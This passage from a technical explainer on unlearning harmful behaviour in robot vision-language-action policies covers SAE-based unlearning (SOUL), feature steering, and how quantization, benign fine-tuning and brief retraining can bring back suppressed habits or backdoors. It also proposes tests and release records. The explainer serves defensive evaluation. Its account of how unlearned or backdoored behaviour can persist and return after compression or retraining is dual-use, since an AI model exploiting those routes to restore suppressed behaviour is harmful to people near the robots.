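The finished policy runs without the SAE, so it avoids the failures that an SAE's reconstruction errors can cause. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of a middle layer of OpenVLA with an SAE's reconstruction. The reconstruction captured 99.9 percent of the variation, yet OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68 percent to zero. Small errors can move an action into a different bin, and the arm typically came to a standstill. The SAE evidently missed something that OpenVLA needs, and SOUL can't target anything its own SAE misses.

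### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Lee and colleagues tested OpenVLA on three LIBERO-Plus tasks with altered lighting and backgrounds, and π0.5 on six pick-and-place tasks in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Policy | Rollouts with a hallucination | Task success | Success without hallucination | Failure without hallucination |
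|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, original | 70.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| OpenVLA, gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| OpenVLA, SOUL | 44.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% | 4.0% |
| π0.5, original | 40.0% | 41.9% | 39.0% | 21.0% |
| π0.5, gradient ascent | 60.0% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| π0.5, SOUL | 22.9% | 54.3% | 52.4% | 24.7% |

The percentages suggest 50 rollouts per policy for OpenVLA and 105 for π0.5. With that many rollouts, chance is unlikely to explain either drop in hallucinations, but it would produce a difference in task success as large as π0.5's about one time in fourteen.

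Gradient ascent made hallucinations more frequent and reduced task success to nearly zero. It eliminated place hallucinations on both models, but probably only because the arm seldom got as far as putting anything down. A developer who measured only that stage would have wrongly concluded that the policy was repaired.

The researchers ran 50 rollouts across both models on a real Franka arm. Success without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points, and failures with hallucination fell by 22 points. If each model had 25 rollouts, the 20-point rise is about five more successes without hallucination per model.

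On average, SOUL preserved 89 percent of what the policies had done correctly before, counting both successful tasks and single events without a hallucination. Some or all of the 11 percent loss may be due to chance, because π0.5 starts each prediction from random numbers and might not repeat every success even without unlearning. Running the original policy twice would show how much of the loss is chance.

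SOUL also turned 40 percent of failed tasks into successes and corrected 78 percent of hallucinated events. The 78 percent covers all three stages, and the improvement was smaller for grasping, where errors usually start. Grasp hallucinations on OpenVLA fell from 70 to 44 percent of rollouts.

### Forgetting or new learning

Strengthening success features teaches the policy as well as making it forget, so the gains might have little to do with unlearning. Lee and colleagues removed or simplified parts of the method to see which mattered. The table averages the results for both models.

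| Version | Rollouts with a hallucination | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 55.0% | 34.0% |
| Full SOUL | 33.5% | 56.2% |
| No strengthening of success features | 36.8% | 55.2% |
| Score uses only H − ½(C + N) | 39.9% | 50.7% |
| Features chosen by single tokens | 41.5% | 47.3% |
| Features averaged over the whole image | 45.8% | 42.7% |

Suppression alone produced nearly all of the improvement, so new learning from the retain loss explains little of it. Choosing features by region mattered much more, since averaging activations over the whole image lost more than half of the reduction in hallucinations.

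The experiments don't show whether a developer needs an SAE. SOUL requires a collection of clean successes, and ordinary fine-tuning on those rollouts might also reduce hallucinations. The paper compares SOUL only with gradient ascent, on the grounds that no unlearning baseline for robot policies existed, although Ranjan and Polyzou had applied NPO and other methods to OpenVLA six months earlier. It also doesn't describe any test on tasks that weren't used to choose the features.

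State hallucination is a convenient target for unlearning. It is frequent, so developers can collect examples by running the policy, and it makes the robot fail, so suppressing it helps the robot do its job. A backdoor offers neither advantage, and one like GoBA probably uses many of the features that the policy needs for ordinary tasks.

A developer who knew the trigger could replace the hallucination failures with triggered rollouts and look for features that respond to the trigger. For GoBA, the highest-scoring feature might be one that represents the box. Suppressing it could stop the arm from picking up the box, but might also make the policy less likely to avoid the box.

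### Steering features while the robot runs

Developers can also change features during operation without changing the weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this without an SAE. They picked neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "low" and fixed their activations at a high value. On a real arm, this produced slower and lower movements, but the neurons for "fast" and "high" had little effect. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes simple linear calculations to read a feature from a layer and push it towards a desired range.

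Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SteerAct*, offer the closest comparison with SOUL. From 24 rollouts per task, labelled as successes or failures, their software picks the SAE feature whose rises and falls differ most between the two outcomes. While the robot runs, it changes a token's list h to

h′ = h + α d

where d is the feature's direction and α the strength, which can be negative. The software intervenes only when it has seen enough of the rollout to judge and the feature's recent pattern looks more like past failures than past successes.

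With π0.5, steering raised average success from 69.0 to 77.7 percent on nine simulated tasks with grippers and from 62.3 to 71.9 percent on nine with robotic hands. On three real-world tasks, it raised average success from 31.1 to 52.2 percent. Steering made each decision take about 8 percent longer in simulation. The timing of the steering also mattered. On another benchmark, steering raised success from 23.6 to 36.1 percent with the two checks but lowered it to 22.4 percent without them.

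The right place to intervene differs between models. Jin and colleagues set single features to zero, choosing ones whose activity changed at key moments such as a grasp. Doing this in OpenVLA's last layer lowered average success from 68.0 to 48.8 percent. In π0.5, it lowered success by less than 3 points in the vision-language backbone but often reduced it to zero in the action expert. On a real arm, they limited the strength of their edits because badly tuned edits can cause large, dangerous movements.

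SOUL analysed features in the same π0.5 backbone and still changed the robot's behaviour. The difference may be that it acted on several features at once, but its adapters may also have changed much more than the chosen features.

Like a run-time image filter, steering protects only robots that have the extra software. SOUL's adapters are deployed with the policy and add no steering step, though the behaviour could still return. Steering is easier to adjust or switch off, so it is useful for testing an edit in simulation first. A developer could turn down SOUL's five chosen features at run time and count the hallucinations before training any adapters. If the number didn't fall, the features might accompany the error without causing it, and the developer would have reason to look for others.

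## Checking that the behaviour is gone

The hallucinations that remained after SOUL were visible to anyone watching the robot. It is harder to catch a policy that behaves well in every test but misbehaves again after a routine change, such as compression to fit the robot's computer. Developers therefore need to test whether the behaviour still appears and how easily it comes back. When Ranjan and Polyzou compressed their unlearned VLAs, violations became more frequent with most methods. A little retraining often brings unlearned behaviour back in language models, but whether it does so in VLAs is not known.

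### Suppression and removal

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's weights, from suppression, which keeps unwanted information out of the model's outputs. Ranjan and Polyzou describe VLA-Forget as an approximate method that doesn't guarantee erasure, and they leave open whether it removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression.

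A model's outputs alone can't prove that a behaviour is gone, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. The outputs ended up matching almost perfectly, so the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean.

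But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The formerly bilingual model's weights must therefore have kept something its outputs no longer showed. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

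Removing a behaviour from a robot means removing it only where it is unwanted. The kitchen robot still needs the blade-first movement to put knives in its block, so it only has to lose the link between that movement and a waiting hand. Anyone with suitable demonstrations could teach it the habit again, so a reasonable standard is that it should relearn the habit no faster than a similar policy that never had it.

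### Seven tests

The first tests below don't change the policy's weights. The later ones do, so a developer should run them on copies. After any repair, the developer should repeat all the tests in order, because a repair can break something that worked before.

| Test | What failure looks like for the knife handover |
|---|---|
| 1. Full rollouts | The blade still turns towards the hand, or the arm makes a different dangerous movement |
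| 2. Reworded instructions, new objects, altered triggers | The robot hands over the bread knife safely but offers scissors blade first |
| 3. Neighbouring tasks | The robot no longer puts knives in the block or passes spoons |
| 4. Quantization | The habit reappears in the compressed model |
| 5. Later benign fine-tuning | The habit reappears after a customer teaches the robot harmless tasks |
| 6. Brief retraining on a few forget examples | The habit returns faster than a comparison policy learns it |
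| 7. Probes of internal activity | Signals that used to precede the habit are still present |

### Rollouts, variations and neighbouring tasks

Several of VLA-Forget's measures count a large error in predicting the recorded actions as good forgetting, even though the arm may now be doing something just as harmful. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that gradient ascent, which increases this error, made hallucinations more frequent. Only a full rollout shows what the arm does instead.

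Testers have to define harm before they start. *RedVLA* defines three kinds, and its definitions also suit tests after unlearning. The first kind happens in a single moment, as when a blade touches a hand. The second builds up, as when the robot's arm repeatedly bumps a glass. The third depends on the order of events, as when the robot picks up a knife and then swings it over someone's arm.

Testers should also record whether the robot touched any object that mattered to the task, because a robot whose policy has collapsed could wave its arm in empty space and have a violation rate of zero. Ranjan and Polyzou's procedure includes checks for jerky movement and for a gripper that keeps opening and closing, which could reveal milder damage.

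The second test needs variations that the unlearning didn't use, such as other knives, other hands and other ways of asking. For a backdoor, it needs the versions of the trigger that the developer kept out of purification. A model that fails this test still has the behaviour, but passing is only weak evidence that the behaviour has been removed. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), researchers used gradient ascent to make the language model Yi-6B forget material on which it had scored 78.9. The model then scored only 0.03 both on reworded questions and with a standard jailbreak prompt, but brief retraining restored its score to 78.2.

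A robot still needs the second test because it will meet such variations at work. The survey *SoK* (2025) also warns that a language model may suppress one exact sequence but still reveal the knowledge when given partial cues. Similarly, a robot's policy might have unlearned only one view of the bread knife.

In the third test, engineers run the old and new policies from the same starting scenes and count the tasks that the new policy can no longer do. An average success rate can hide these losses. If 10 of 100 test scenes involve the knife block, a policy could start failing all 10, gain 10 successes with drawers and keep the same average. None of VLA-Forget's six published measures covers the boundary set separately, so its results don't show whether similar but legitimate behaviour survived.

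### Why compression can undo unlearning

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced values. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the spacing for N bits as

Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where max|w| is the size of the largest weight in a group. If that weight is 200, the spacing is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits.

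Suppose unlearning changes another weight in the group from 30 to 34. At 4 bits, both values round to 25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 34.4, so the change survives. A change of 4 survives 4-bit rounding only if it crosses the boundary between two rounded values. With evenly spread weights, this would happen about 16 percent of the time.

Developers keep the changes to a model's weights small to protect its other abilities. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that if compression rounds enough weights back to their old values, the compressed model becomes practically indistinguishable from a compressed copy of the original.

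Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested versions of gradient ascent and NPO on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods that also protected other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21 percent of what they should have forgotten. After 4-bit quantization, this rose to 83 percent. One model's score for reciting the novels word for word rose from 0.4 to 66.0, compared with 99.8 before unlearning. Two more elaborate ways of rounding to 4 bits gave similar results on the news articles. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference.

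Gradient ascent without any protection destroyed the model, which scored zero even on the knowledge it should have kept. It seemed to resist quantization only because of this damage.

### VLA-Forget at 8 and 4 bits

Ranjan and Polyzou ran this test on OpenVLA with data from Open X-Embodiment. The table shows the share of safety violations. The full-precision figures come from their main experiment.

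| Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| SalUn | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | 5% | 12% | 16% |
| NPO | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| VLA-Forget | 5% | 6% | 8% |

At full precision, the models unlearned with gradient ascent and VLA-Forget had the same violation rate. When quantized to 4 bits, the gradient ascent model had twice as many violations as the VLA-Forget model. A developer who tested only the full-precision models would have missed this difference.

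VLA-Forget's own increase, from 5 to 8 percent, is less certain. It is within the usual variation between training runs, and the paper doesn't give the number of rollouts. Reliably distinguishing 5 percent from 8 percent takes roughly 1,000 rollouts of each version. The captions of the main results also mention five random seeds, while the paper's list of settings gives only one.

SalUn's violations went against the trend, falling from 12 to 8 percent at 8 bits and reaching only 10 percent at 4 bits. Ranjan and Polyzou don't explain this. Better forgetting probably isn't the reason, because SalUn's score for forgetting the recorded actions got worse, from 89 to 87 and then 78. Compression may have made the policy too clumsy to complete the forbidden action, or the difference may be chance. Task success after compression would help decide between these explanations, but the quantization table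 doesn't include it.

VLA-Forget's unlearning may survive compression better because the method trains adapters. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* that adapters allow larger, more concentrated weight changes, which are more likely to survive rounding. They merged the trained adapters into Llama 2 before compressing it to 4 bits. One of their measures tests how easily an outsider can tell whether the model was trained on the forgotten text, compared with a model that never was. The ideal score is 0, and with one unlearning method adapters moved the score from −25.68 to −5.86.

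The order of merging and compression matters. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) kept the adapters separate from a compressed base model and simulated rounding the adapters to 4 bits. When the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, this rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8 to 26.2 percent. They report no such recovery at 4 bits when they merged the adapters into the base model first.

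Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit compression is harmless, but their evidence is weak. At 8 bits, accuracy on the questions to be forgotten was zero even for methods that had failed to unlearn them, including one with 63.6 percent accuracy at full precision. This suggests that the simulated compression damaged the model. Their proposed remedy kept accuracy on these questions at about 4 percent at both full precision and 4 bits. However, its accuracy on the questions to be retained was only 4.5 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for gradient ascent.

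Unlearned behaviour doesn't always return when a model is compressed. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning held at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits.

Rounding works the same way on a robot's weights as on a chatbot's, but the size of the effect may differ. Compression can also shift a robot's movements slightly, which could cause new failures unrelated to the old behaviour. The developer should therefore repeat the first three tests on the exact file that will run on the robot.

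### Later training on harmless data

Customers often train a robot further on their own tasks. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that further training on harmless data can bring back content a language model has unlearned, even if the data don't contain it. The paper's subtitle calls syntax the "hidden driver" of such failures, which suggests that harmless text is riskier when it has the same syntax as the unlearned text.

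For a robot, the counterpart could be harmless demonstrations of the same movement. The kitchen robot learned to offer knives blade first from spoon handovers, so it may start doing so again if a customer records fifty more for fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning, which can weaken a backdoor, could therefore revive an unlearned habit.

Nobody appears to have tested on a robot whether unlearned behaviour stays gone after further fine-tuning. In the real-arm experiments with SOUL, the researchers fine-tuned each policy for its task before unlearning the hallucinations, so the results show only that unlearning can repair a policy that has already been fine-tuned.

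A developer can test whether a customer's fine-tuning might bring the unlearned behaviour back by fine-tuning a copy of the policy on ordinary new tasks, including some that resemble that behaviour, and then repeating the rollouts. If violations become more frequent, the developer can forbid further training, require new tests after it, or require that the training data include the unlearning examples.

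### Brief retraining on forget examples

The sixth test measures how much of the behaviour is left in the weights, so it is useful even if no customer would deliberately teach a robot to point knives at people.

It is hard to tell whether retraining uncovers old knowledge or teaches it again. To separate the two, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the forgotten facts into two groups, so that facts in one gave no clues about those in the other. They retrained the unlearned models on one group and tested them on the other. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. Since the retraining did not reveal those facts, they must still have been in the weights.

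This design only partly carries over to robot policies. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, but a policy that learns to offer a bread knife blade first will probably do the same with a paring knife. If the habit returned with the paring knife after retraining on the bread knife, that wouldn't prove the policy had kept it through unlearning. The developer also needs to give the same brief retraining to a comparison policy that never had the habit. If the unlearned policy picks up the habit clearly faster than the comparison policy, the unlearning mostly suppressed the habit rather than removed it.

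Such a comparison policy is expensive because the developer has to train it without the demonstrations that caused the habit. If the policy acquired the habit in the last round of fine-tuning, the developer has to repeat only that round. If the developer can train the comparison policy, it may be the better one to release.

Newer methods have reduced the problem in language models but haven't solved it:

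- *BLADE* (2026) had the best overall score of eight methods in one test of forgetting invented authors, but its results got worse after retraining on the forgotten material.
- Models treated with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearned more slowly than those treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a model retrained without the material.
- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning mainly alters the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, which retraining easily reverses. Its own method targets weaker patterns, which recover less.

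Deeb and Roger warn that unlearning may look more durable when the model learned the material in a separate fine-tuning phase rather than during its original training. A robotics team that plants a habit by fine-tuning and then removes it could therefore overestimate how well the same unlearning method would work on a habit learned from the original demonstrations.

Neither Ranjan and Polyzou nor the developers of SOUL ran a relearning test, so it is unknown whether their methods removed the behaviour or only suppressed it. No relearning test on a robot policy is known as of October 2026.

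### Copying the behaviour into a new model

If a policy fails the relearning test, the experiment with Korean suggests that distillation could help. Lee, Foote and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then distilled it by training a new model, with random starting weights, to copy its outputs. The new models relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned originals, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

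Because training a new model is expensive, the researchers also tried damaging the old one only partly. They mixed its weights θ with random noise N,

θ′ = (1 − α) θ + αβN

and trained the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. Here α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 only noise is left. A higher α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

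The results were worse on Gemma 2, a more realistic model with 2 billion weights. It relearned knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons more slowly, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88 percent. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect their repair training was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

A robotics team would find it hard to start from random weights, because a VLA gets much of its understanding of images and words from earlier training on non-robotics data. The team could instead start the new policy from the original vision-language model, which has never controlled an arm and so can't have learned the habit from demonstrations. They would then train it to copy the actions of the old policy after unlearning. This method is untested on robots, and the new policy would learn any harmful action the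 old one still produced in the training scenes.

### Probes of internal activity

In the examples shown for SOUL, the features linked to hallucination became less active after unlearning, and those linked to success became more active. This confirms that the training changed these features as intended, but it's weak evidence that the behaviour is gone. SOUL was trained to suppress those hallucination features, and the remaining hallucinations may come from other features.

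A better probe uses signals that the training did not use. The developer could record the original policy's internal activity just before safe and unsafe handovers and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The developer could then train a similar classifier on the unlearned policy's activity in the same scenes and check whether this classifier can still predict where the original policy would have turned the blade.

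Even if the classifier predicts successfully, that wouldn't prove that the habit remains. The policy has to detect the knife and the hand to behave safely, and the classifier might be relying on that information alone. The developer again needs to compare the policy with one that never had the habit. Ranjan and Polyzou leave such probing to future work. Probes come last because their results are the hardest to interpret, and a probe that finds no trace of the habit shouldn't outweigh a rollout in which the policy acts harmfully.

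### What 299 clean trials show

Suppose the robot completes every test handover without pointing the blade at anyone. If the true rate of harmful acts is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a rate of 1 percent, this chance first drops below 5 percent at 299 trials:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If no harmful act occurs in 299 trials, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent at the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a harmful act.

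Small tests can miss unsafe behaviour that remains after a repair. *RedVLA* used ten trials per scenario, which was enough to expose behaviour that occurred most of the time. But ten clean trials after a repair would show only that the rate is below about 26 percent. A policy that violates safety in 8 percent of cases, like the 4-bit version of VLA-Forget, would pass a ten-trial test 43 percent of the time.

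The trials also have to be independent. If a simulated policy always picks its most likely action, starting it 299 times from the same scene produces the same rollout each time, which counts as one trial. Testers should draw the positions, objects, hands and wording at random from the conditions the robot will meet.

The result applies only to the mixture of conditions tested. If the 299 trials consist of 23 trials with each of 13 knives, the 1 percent limit holds for the average over all the knives. For any single knife, 23 clean trials show only that the rate is below about 12 percent. The rate could be much higher for a knife that wasn't among the 13, and if no trial contains a backdoor's trigger, the test provides no evidence about whether that backdoor is gone.

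The developer has to set the number of trials in advance. Leaving out a trial that goes wrong, or restarting with the same policy until a run has no harmful acts, would make the calculation meaningless. A plan that allows one harmful act needs 473 trials to support the same 1 percent limit. If the developer repairs the policy, the count starts again at zero.

The behaviour may still be too common even if it occurs less than 1 percent of the time. If a robot hands over a knife 20 times a day and points the blade at the person in 1 percent of handovers, that happens about once every five days.

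### The release record

VLA-Forget's procedure ends with an audit report and the adapter weights as well as the finished policy. The report covers tests on the three example sets at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits. A record for release should let someone else repeat the tests and undo the change, so it needs to include more:

- The exact files: checksums for the original weights, the adapters and the compressed model that runs on the robot, along with the order of merging and rounding.
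- The behaviour: what the robot did, how testers found it, what they count as harm, and the forget, retain and boundary sets.
- The change: the method, its settings and any earlier unlearning of the same policy.
- The results: figures before and after unlearning for each of the seven tests, with the number of rollouts, the conditions and every failure.
- The limits: conditions that nobody tested, and changes that require new tests, such as further fine-tuning or a new camera.
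- The way back: an approved earlier version, who can order a return to it, and how long the switch takes.

Ranjan and Polyzou warn that repeated unlearning could gradually make a policy less reliable, so the record should include earlier changes. After each new change, the developer should also repeat the tests for previously unlearned behaviours.

A developer can easily undo unlearning done with an adapter if they keep the adapter separate from the original weights. Once they merge the two and round the result into one compressed file, nobody can recover the exact original weights from that file, so the record should include the locations of stored copies of both the adapter and the original weights.

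Removing the adapters also brings back the behaviour they were meant to suppress. If the kitchen robot starts dropping plates after unlearning, restoring the previous version will fix that, but the robot may again offer knives blade first. The developer therefore needs a fallback that avoids both problems, such as the previous version with knife handovers disabled outside the model, and should test it before release too. If no such version exists, the fallback is to stop the robot.
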